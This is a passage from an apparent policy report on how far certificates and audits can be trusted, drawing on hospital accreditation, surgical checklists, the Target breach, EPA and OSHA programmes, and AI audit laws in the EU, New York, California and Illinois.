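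Mexico is the main exception. Hospitals there needed accreditation to treat patients covered by Seguro Popular, a public insurance scheme whose money went to the state governments. Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) that states therefore wanted their hospitals to pass whether or not care improved. The Ministry of Health, which awarded accreditation, was also part of the system that ran most of the hospitals. Earlier interviews suggested that some hospitals passed by borrowing equipment or staff from one another.

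Gutiérrez and colleagues analysed public hospitals from 2000 to 2017 and found no general improvement after accreditation. In one of their two analyses, deaths in ministry hospitals rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges. They thought it unlikely that newly accredited hospitals had attracted sicker patients, because few patients knew which hospitals were accredited.

The evidence that accreditation caused harm is weaker than the evidence that it brought no benefit. The rise in deaths is relative to the model's prediction, and the average death rate in accredited ministry hospitals was lower after accreditation than before. The team's other analysis, which compared accredited hospitals with similar unaccredited ones, found no significant change in overall deaths, though deaths from diabetes increased. Some bloodstream infections became rarer. It is safer to conclude that accreditation did little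 for patients in a system that paid for the certificate and had few ways to check whether hospitals deserved it.

### Checklists that staff complete on paper

A checklist is much smaller than an accreditation survey, but it can fail in the same way. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The checks include confirming who the patient is and counting the instruments.

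*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported a trial of the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined the results.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 |
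|---|---|---|
| Operations or patients, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, and the reported rate barely changed.

One possible explanation is that the checklist records were wrong. Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital for *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024). Nurses often ticked every box on the electronic form before the operation began, including the box for the discussion at the end, which teams rarely held. They did this partly because an empty box could lead to an error report weeks later, when nobody remembered the operation. Many also thought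 they had no real option to tick "no", and some surgeons did not welcome questions. The health ministry used the compliance figure in its funding decisions, but at the time nobody audited it.

Records can overstate how much of a safety check staff carry out. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. The records showed 89 per cent of checklist items as done, but on video staff completed only 47 per cent. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent allergy check did not count. Even so, a manager who saw only the records would not have known how much of the spoken checklist teams were skipping.

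Other Canadian hospitals had similar problems. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, and several described staff marking checklists complete when they weren't. Many hospitals had offered little training. Lucian Leape of Harvard also doubted Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures, in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

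False records might explain the whole difference between the two studies. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that checklists cut surgical deaths by 43 per cent, and a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. If Ontario's teams did no better, and a half-finished checklist achieves nothing, deaths would have fallen by about 17 per cent. Ontario's data are compatible with a fall of up to about 20 per cent. But the hospitals behind the 43 per cent must have skipped some checks too, so this calculation favours the checklist by understating the fall to expect in Ontario.

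The other explanation is that the early results overstated the benefit. The 2009 trial compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, with no control group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care, as American hospitals seem to do in inspection week. Journals are also more likely to publish improvements than disappointing results. *Safety of surgery*, a review of the pooled studies, found that all of them favoured the checklist but rated confidence in their results "critically low".

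Both explanations are probably partly right. Ontario's compliance figure could not help anyone choose between them, and this matters for certificates. A hospital where teams used the checklist well and one where nurses ticked the boxes in advance would both have reported 100 per cent.

### Target's certificate and its alarms

Shops that take payment cards have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). John Mulligan, then finance chief of the American retailer Target, told a Senate committee in written answers that the security firm Trustwave had certified Target as compliant on 20 September 2013. That November and December, thieves stole 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers, according to *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014). A later edition, the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial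 Data Breaches*, put Target's costs at $248 million.

Target hired investigators from Verizon within days of the breach. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained their findings, which showed that an attacker who got into the network could reach every cash register in every store. Such a basic weakness had almost certainly been there in September.

Target's equipment detected the attack. IBTimes UK quotes Senate staff's finding that the company "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings", including some about the installation of malicious software. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) traces the attack step by step, from the first break-in to the transfer of the data to a server in Eastern Europe.

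This evidence does not prove that the certificate made Target complacent. Target had paid for firewalls and malware detection, which a company that thought its certificate was enough might not have done. Its staff may have ignored the warnings because they got too many of them. The case is better evidence that a certified company can have a serious weakness without anybody noticing, and that detection is useless if nobody acts on it. In the earlier chatbot model, *d* was the chance of catching a fault before it did harm, and an alarm that staff ignore does not increase *d*.

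*Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) reports that Trustwave had approved at least six other companies that later suffered breaches, including Heartland, a large payment processor. That count alone doesn't show that Trustwave's reviews were poor, because it reviewed some of the country's largest companies, which thieves most want to rob. To judge its work, we would need to know how many companies it had passed and how often similar companies with other assessors were breached.

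### Audits that correct the paperwork

The hospital and checklist studies show a weakness of auditing that researchers have described in many industries, which is that auditors can examine the record of the work more easily than the work itself. In the best-known account, *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that an organisation can respond in two ways. It can set up separate staff and documents to satisfy the auditors, which leaves the real work much as it was. Or it can let the audit shape the work, so that people spend their time on whatever they can show to an auditor.

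Ontario's nurses illustrate the first response, as they kept the form in good order while the surgeons carried on as before. The second response may be harder to spot because the organisation really does comply. A software team that spends its week documenting known risks has less time to look for new ones, and an auditor who reads the documents will see only an improvement.

Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* to mean safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. For example, an engineer might carry out a hazard analysis on a design that managers have already decided to build. If no result would have changed their decision, the managers learn nothing they were willing to act on, but they still feel safer. In Abraham Wald's terms, if a bad product is as likely to get a favourable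 report as a good one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report should not change anyone's opinion of the product.

In *Audit Masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined the corrective actions in safety audit reports and found that they mostly dealt with paperwork and seldom with physical hazards. For instance, an auditor might ask a firm to update the signature on a procedure for working at height without asking whether the scaffolding is sound.

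A missing signature can matter, because it may be the first sign that nobody has read the procedure. But a firm can close 20 such findings and report a successful audit without changing its scaffolding. A buyer can learn very little from the number of corrections without knowing what the firm corrected.

### Certified workplaces with fewer injuries

If audits were only ritual, certified firms would have as many accidents as others. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel tested this in their 2024 paper, *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, by matching certification records to injury data from American workplaces. They studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. OHSAS 18001 covers an organisation's procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI.

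They found that workplaces that sought the certificate were already safer than average, and that after certification their injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20 per cent compared with similar workplaces. A buyer who preferred certified suppliers for either reason would therefore have been right. Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe's privacy seals, where certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

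The injury figures come from employers, who may record fewer injuries when a certificate is at stake, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, a fall of a fifth is large, and it is the best evidence that management-system certificates have some value. A written rule that someone must investigate each accident will prevent some later ones if the investigator has the power to make changes.

An injured worker is hard to overlook, and a manager who keeps seeing the same injury knows which machine to check, but a hiring tool's mistakes may never be noticed. The experience with OHSAS 18001 is therefore a reason to expect some benefit from ISO/IEC 42001, though perhaps less where the harm is invisible.

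### What hospitals do with AI models

We know more about how hospitals check their AI than about how other deployers do. Many hospitals use models to predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment. A model that works well in one hospital may do worse in another where patients are older or staff record information differently. A supplier's test results come from other hospitals' patients, so they may not hold for the hospital using the model.

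In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65 per cent of hospitals used AI or predictive models, and most of those got them from the supplier of their electronic records. Of the hospitals using models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. In a federal survey for 2024, roughly four in five users reported some evaluation of accuracy.

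The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and Ontario's 98 per cent is a reason not to treat them as exact. A hospital that tested one model out of ten might also answer yes. The surveys also don't show that a certificate or a supplier's assurance caused the others to stop. Some hospitals have no data scientist, and testing for bias requires more patients and more expertise than testing overall accuracy.

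A basic check need not be large, though. Suppose a supplier claims that its model catches 80 per cent of patients with a dangerous infection, and a hospital wants to know whether the figure on its own wards is as low as 60 per cent. The hospital would need about 36 infected patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shortfall. If one patient in 50 is infected, it would have to follow about 1,800 admissions, which a medium-sized hospital has in a couple of months. The laborious part is having a doctor review the records to establish who was infected.

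### Recalls after clearance

A research letter by Lee and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised for sale by November 2024. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls, covering 60 of the devices (about 6 per cent). The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices that had not undergone clinical validation, meaning tests of how they perform on real patients.

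The high number of early recalls suggests that the first year after a pass is a poor time to relax scrutiny. The pattern is partly due to timing, because the FDA authorised many of these devices too recently for them to have had a late recall. A recall does not always mean that patients were in danger, and the device may stay on the market, since the manufacturer can often correct the software on devices already in use.

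The other 94 per cent are not necessarily safe, because a recall happens only if somebody notices a fault and reports it. A device is more likely to be recalled if the hospital using it checks its readings against a doctor's. A fall in recalls could therefore mean that devices had improved or that hospitals had stopped checking them.

### Certificates with little behind them

All these organisations had at least faced a real inspection or filled in a real form. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, responded to reports that some companies might have obtained security compliance certificates by fraud. In *Beyond Badge-Selling*, its technology chief, Catteddu (2026), wrote about why a company would be tempted to do this, without taking a position on the individual cases, which might still be under investigation.

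The reasons are mostly money and repetition. An annual audit costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a company may face more than 100 overlapping sets of requirements, many of which ask for the same evidence in a different format. Small firms can't afford a department for this. Software that gathers the evidence automatically can legitimately cut the cost, but a customer who needs a certificate quickly to close a sale may not care much how thorough it is. Catteddu argues that when buyers measure assurance by the volume of documents, "the market naturally optimizes for paperwork, not security". The argument is reasonable, though the Alliance has an interest in it because it runs a competing assurance programme.

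Developers who expect to fail have the most reason to seek out an issuer that tests nothing, which makes empty certificates more harmful than they would be if spread evenly. In the earlier model, 100 of the 1,000 chatbots give dangerous advice, and the risk after a pass from an honest assessor is 2.2 per cent. If a tenth of the chatbots, chosen at random, get empty certificates instead, the risk rises to 3 per cent. If half of the faulty chatbots go to the empty issuer and all the sound ones go to the honest assessor, 60 of the 960 certified chatbots are faulty and the risk is 6.3 per cent. For a buyer who can't tell the two issuers apart, certification then reduces the risk by only about half as much as it would if the honest assessor tested every chatbot.

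## How regulators and courts respond to a certificate

Buyers have few ways to tell a thorough assessor from a careless one. Regulators have more, because they can enter factories, demand records and impose fines. But they have too few inspectors to visit every site, so they too look for signs of which companies they can leave alone. After someone has been hurt, courts must decide how far having passed an earlier assessment excuses the company.

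### Companies that report their own violations

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, under which it can reduce or waive penalties for companies that look for their own violations of environmental law, report them promptly and correct them. The policy does not promise fewer inspections. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether inspectors still visited these companies less often, and whether the companies deserved it.

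A self-report works like a certificate, even though no assessor has passed anything, because the EPA cannot see how good a company's internal checks are and has to judge them by outward signs. Toffel and Short argue that self-reporting is harder to fake than most such signs. The company must pay for regular internal audits and then admit to breaking the law, which a company with a lot to hide would rather not do. EPA staff disagreed about what a self-report implies. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a company that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

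The study used records of inspections under the Clean Air Act from 1991 to 2003. Facilities that report themselves have often had a lot of recent attention from inspectors, so comparing them with all other facilities would be misleading. Toffel and Short therefore matched each self-reporting facility with others in the same industry that had not reported themselves but had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed both groups for up to five years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves.

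| Facilities that reported themselves | Inspections, relative to matched facilities | Accidental toxic releases, relative to matched facilities |
|---|---|---|
| All | −17% | −20% |
| With a clean recent record | −23% | −23% |
| With recent violations | no significant change | −7%, not significant |

The reduction in inspections was modest. In an earlier draft, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), the matched facilities averaged about 0.62 inspections a year. At that rate, a 17 per cent cut means about one fewer inspection every ten years.

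Inspectors also seem to have relaxed at the right facilities. The accidental releases in the table come from events such as ruptured tanks, which good internal audits ought to prevent, and they fell most clearly at the facilities where inspectors had relaxed. Inspectors did not noticeably relax at facilities with recent violations, which showed no clear improvement. That group was small, however, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

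The 2007 draft instead measured improvement by the share of inspections that found no violation. The odds of a clean inspection roughly doubled after a facility reported itself. But as the draft points out, an inspector who thinks well of a company may cite it for fewer violations, so the regulator's records could show an improvement that had not happened. Accidental releases are better evidence because facilities report them, so inspectors' goodwill does not affect the count, although a facility could leave some out. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also concluded that the relief was warranted.

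Most violations that companies disclose under the policy concern reporting and record-keeping, so a company could admit to small faults to distract from large ones. The results suggest that inspectors were not often fooled, probably because they read each disclosure alongside the company's record.

### When to send inspectors elsewhere

Inspections can reduce harm as well as find violations. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15 per cent on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Skipping an inspection therefore means losing that reduction, which is worthwhile only if the inspector can do more good elsewhere.

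Suppose that 5 per cent of plants with a good sign, such as a certificate, are breaking the law, against 15 per cent of the rest, and that inspections find every violation that exists. If a regulator moves 20 inspections from the first group to the second, it can expect them to find three violations instead of one. If it cancels those 20 inspections to save money, they find none. If it stops visiting the first group altogether, it can no longer tell whether that group's violation rate is still 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the rate had tripled, it would need to inspect about 50 of those plants at random.

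The Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) go further than the EPA did. Since 1982, they have let workplaces with comprehensive safety management and low injury rates apply for exemption from routine inspections. OSHA visits each workplace before admitting it and again every few years, and it still investigates deaths, serious accidents and formal complaints.

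OSHA reports that injury rates at these workplaces are about half the average for their industries. This is weak evidence that the programmes work, because workplaces need a low rate to join. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA still lacked the data to assess its voluntary programmes fully in 2004, as quoted in Toffel and Short's 2007 draft. In 2009, the GAO found that OSHA had still not set goals or measures for the programmes, and had let some workplaces stay in them after fatal accidents without documenting any review of whether they still qualified.

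The exemption itself is defensible. Workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 also turned out to be safer than others, so inspectors with limited time have good reason to go elsewhere. OSHA's mistake was to leave the exemption in place after a death, when it had new and serious evidence about that workplace. Directing inspections away from certified firms is sound if something other than the certificate shows that they are safer, if inspectors go to riskier places instead, and if random visits or accident reports would reveal a change. Otherwise the regulator will find few problems at certified firms because it isn't looking there.

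AI regulators will have more trouble meeting the last condition, because a hiring tool's mistakes are much harder to notice than a workplace injury.

### What a pass is worth in an American court

In most American injury suits, a manufacturer's compliance with safety rules counts in its favour but does not decide the case. A jury can hear that a ladder met every federal standard and still find its design defective. Lawmakers can give compliance more weight by creating a presumption, which makes the injured person produce evidence to overcome it, or a safe harbour, which protects anyone who meets a set condition from some kinds of liability. The strongest effect is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces the state rules under which people sue.

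Two Supreme Court cases about the device maker Medtronic show how much can depend on what the assessor examined. The Court decided both under a 1976 law that bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to others already on sale, a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. The FDA had not decided in its review whether the pacemaker's design was safe, so there was no federal design requirement for state law to contradict.

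In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred the Riegels' claims about the design and labelling of a balloon catheter that had FDA premarket approval. Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when the catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen an artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. For premarket approval, the FDA examines evidence of a device's safety and effectiveness, spending about 1,200 hours on an average application.

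The contrast makes some sense under the earlier probability model, since a review 60 times as long should catch more faults and leave fewer for a court to find. Justice Scalia, who wrote the *Riegel* opinion, also argued that a jury sees the patient whom the device injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients and had given no sign that it meant to take away their right to sue.

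Another problem with *Riegel* is that the FDA approves a device on the evidence available at the time, yet the approval can still block a suit over an injury ten years later. The FDA can withdraw an approval, and patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design. But a patient who argues that the approved design was bad will generally lose, even if the evidence against it came after the approval.

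More than nine in ten AI medical devices in the United States have reached the market through the FDA's shorter route, which is based on equivalence to a device already on the market. Their makers are usually in the same position as Medtronic in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, where clearance by this route did not block a patient's state-law claims. A hospital therefore should not assume that a court would dismiss a claim about a device because it is "FDA cleared."

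### The European Union's AI Act

Some rules in the EU's AI Act limit further scrutiny of a system after it passes an assessment, while others restart that scrutiny. Most of these rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

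Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. One reason was that the technical standards were late. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so some hiring tools may go without an assessment for years.

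| Article | What it provides | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Authorities presume that a system meeting an approved European standard meets the requirements the standard covers | Limits it |
| 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes planned in advance do not | Restarts it, with an exception |
| 44 | An outside assessor's certificate lasts four or five years at most, and the assessor can suspend or withdraw it | Restarts it |
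| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Keeps it going |
| 82 | Authorities can act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous | Restarts it |

Article 40 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption of conformity. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its *Official Journal*, a provider that follows it does not have to prove separately that it meets the corresponding parts of the law. An authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on record-keeping would not help a provider whose system was inaccurate. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption, because that is not one of the European standards written for the Act.

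Following a standard can also remove the need for an outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may generally assess their own systems if they have applied the approved standards in full. Otherwise they need an independent "notified body". In the other listed areas, including hiring and credit, the Act lets providers assess their own systems whether or not they have applied the standards.

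Self-assessment weakens Article 44, which looks like the EU AI Act's main safeguard against outdated certificates. The article's limits of four years for areas the Act lists as high-risk and five for regulated products apply only to certificates from notified bodies. A company that assesses its own hiring tool has no such certificate to expire, so the original assessment can stand indefinitely unless the tool changes substantially.

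Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, whether the developer or a deployer makes it. A deployer that makes one takes on the provider's duties. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance and documented them in the first assessment. This is sensible for a system that adjusts within narrow limits, since requiring a new assessment after every adjustment would make such systems impossible to sell. But a provider who describes the planned changes loosely could use the exception to keep an old result for what has become a different system.

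Article 72 makes the provider responsible for monitoring, and a related rule requires it to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The provider is well placed to do this because it can see problems across all its customers, but it also has the most to lose from finding them.

Article 82 is the most unusual of the five because it treats compliance and safety as separate matters. If a national authority finds that a system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the company responsible to remove the risk, and having passed is no defence. Its practical weakness is that the authority must first discover the danger and have staff who can evaluate it, and the presumption and the self-assessments give it little reason to look.

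European courts will apply different rules to compensation claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product broke mandatory safety requirements, the court must presume that it was defective. Compliance does not create the opposite presumption, so a court can still find that a product that met the requirements was defective.

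### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires some employers to publish test results and leaves the public to judge them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

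The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 100 of 400 men and 57 of 300 women, the selection rates are 25 and 19 per cent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.76. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that federal agencies have long used as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this result and keep using the tool.

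High ratios do not show that a tool is fair in general, because the audit does not cover age or disability. The audit also does not measure whether the tool can recognise a good candidate. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1 for every large group, although it would be useless for choosing staff.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tools meet that test. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer with no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law.

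Employers have an incentive not to publish a bad ratio, because it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination. They can avoid publishing by deciding that their tool falls outside the law. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than average, much like the scores that AI developers chose to publish on Chatbot Arena.

New York's State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the first two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

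The small number of complaints is not reassuring, because the law relies on employers to tell candidates about a tool, and many candidates will not know that one was used. A department that polices hiring tools therefore has to look for violations itself, whereas OSHA can wait for accident reports at its exempt workplaces.

### California's retreat from legal protection

In 2025 and 2026 American lawmakers took up a more ambitious idea. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess AI developers under government supervision, and in some versions developers that passed would gain protection in court. The successive texts of California's SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects, show how that protection shrank:

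1. An early version made certification an affirmative defence. A developer sued for injury or property damage could defeat the claim by proving that its model or application held a certificate at the time.
2. The next created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.
3. In the law that California enacted on 9 September 2026, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

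The last of these is close to the ordinary American rule about ladders. The effect of the middle version is harder to judge. People who sue for carelessness normally have to prove it anyway, so the effect would have depended on how much evidence judges required to overcome the presumption. The presumption would not have helped defendants against claims that don't depend on carelessness, such as some claims about defective products.

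The case for protecting certified developers is that it gives them a reason to volunteer for an audit. An audit is expensive and may reveal embarrassing faults, so a company that gets nothing in return may prefer to avoid one. Protection also makes the cost of a lawsuit easier to predict, which matters most to small firms, and it spares judges and juries a technical dispute they may be poorly equipped to settle.

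The case against giving certified developers legal protection is that it weakens their incentive to fix what the audit missed. Suppose a developer learns after certification that its system has a fault, which would cost $1 million to fix and do $3 million of harm if left alone. If the people harmed have an even chance of winning in court, the developer expects to pay $1.5 million and will fix the fault. If the certificate cuts their chance to 20 per cent, it expects to pay $600,000 and saves money by doing nothing, though conscience or concern for its reputation may still persuade it to act. The people harmed are also less likely to be compensated, and they had no say in choosing the auditor.

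Which argument wins depends partly on numbers that nobody has yet. Let *n*₀ be the number of developers that would seek certification without protection and *n*₁ the number that would seek it with protection. If certification makes each of them safer by the same amount, and protection then cancels a share *o* of that gain, protection reduces total harm only if

*o* < 1 − *n*₀/*n*₁.

If protection raises the number of developers who have an audit from 20 to 80, it is worthwhile as long as it cancels less than three-quarters of the gain from each audit. If it raises the number from 60 to 80, the limit is one quarter. Where the law requires every developer to have an audit, *n*₀ and *n*₁ are equal, so protection can no longer be justified as a way to encourage audits.

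Some evidence from environmental law suggests that the kind of legal protection matters. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes) compared American states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege laws, which keep the findings of a company's self-audits from being used against it, tended to reduce pollution. Immunity from penalties, a broader protection, increased it. States differ in many other ways, and factory pollution is easier to measure than most harm from AI, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies respond both to the reward for checking and to the penalty for causing harm.

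AI audits may also not yet be good enough to justify strong protection. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court gave decisive weight to a long-established process run by a public agency. A legislature that gave AI audits the same weight would be relying on new private bodies whose methods are still changing.

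### What the enacted state laws require

SB 813 is voluntary, and developers can operate in California without an audit. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organisations. It must also publish a statement that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. This should help keep people who see the statement from reading too much into a certificate.

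The definition of an audit also changed before enactment. Under an earlier text, the auditor would have assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Such an audit is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to a test of the product. The designated organisations are supposed to have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and may well go beyond the definition. A court that hears an audit took place will therefore need to find out whether the auditor tested the system or only reviewed internal controls.

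A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported when the governor signed both bills. The law bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits in the state, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

Illinois went further with a law, SB 315, that requires audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators, describes the Illinois bill as the legislature passed it. Each developer must write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures,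 and assesses the developer's internal controls. The public gets a summary, and state officials can see the full report.

Careless developers cannot opt out of a compulsory audit, which solves one problem in the earlier model. But the developer still writes the plan that the audit checks. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak plan, and the press could then say that the company had passed its safety audit.

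Virginia has only ordered a study. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible and what effect it would have. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year.

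Many of the people arguing over these laws stand to gain or lose money from them. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. The bill's supporters included Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Firms already in the business benefit from a register that keeps out unregistered competitors. The Transparency Coalition, whose account of the state laws is very favourable, helped draft the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

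The opponents had interests too. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting standards in different states. Business groups fighting AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", a reasonable concern that also suited companies that would have to pay for audits. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence both from auditors who say that audits work and from developers who say that they don't.

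Developers have taken different sides. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which itself delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers.

### The White House accord

The newest American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord had no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

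By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their own internal standards are due. An auditor could help improve the standards during that month, but would then be assessing rules it had helped write. Two companies could also set quite different minimums and both truthfully report meeting them.

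Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments or what counts as independence. She warns that customers may mistake a limited finding for a broader endorsement if an auditor agrees to a narrow scope that leaves out major risks. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her point about scope is still correct, and it also applies to her own firm's reports.

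For some months, the public may know only that each company has an auditor. That identifies the issuer, but not the criteria, conditions or result that also make up a certificate as described at the beginning. A regulator who moved staff elsewhere because of this would be relying on an assessment that nobody had yet carried out.

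## Certified products that failed: four cases

Nobody can yet study how the newest AI audits fail, because most of them have not started. But official inquiries and courts have examined certified aircraft, medical implants, dams and building materials that killed or injured people. They usually ask whether the certificate was wrong, and a certificate can be wrong or misleading in three ways:

- A false certificate states that an object met the criteria when it did not, because of fraud or a poor assessment.
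- A narrow certificate is true, but its criteria or conditions leave out the danger.
- An outdated certificate was true when the assessor issued it, but the object, its use or what people know about it has since changed.

These faults need different remedies. A surprise inspection can expose a false certificate but doesn't help with a narrow one, and an expiry date helps only with an outdated one. All three faults differ from a drop in vigilance, which happens only if someone stops checking because of the certificate.

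### The Boeing 737 MAX

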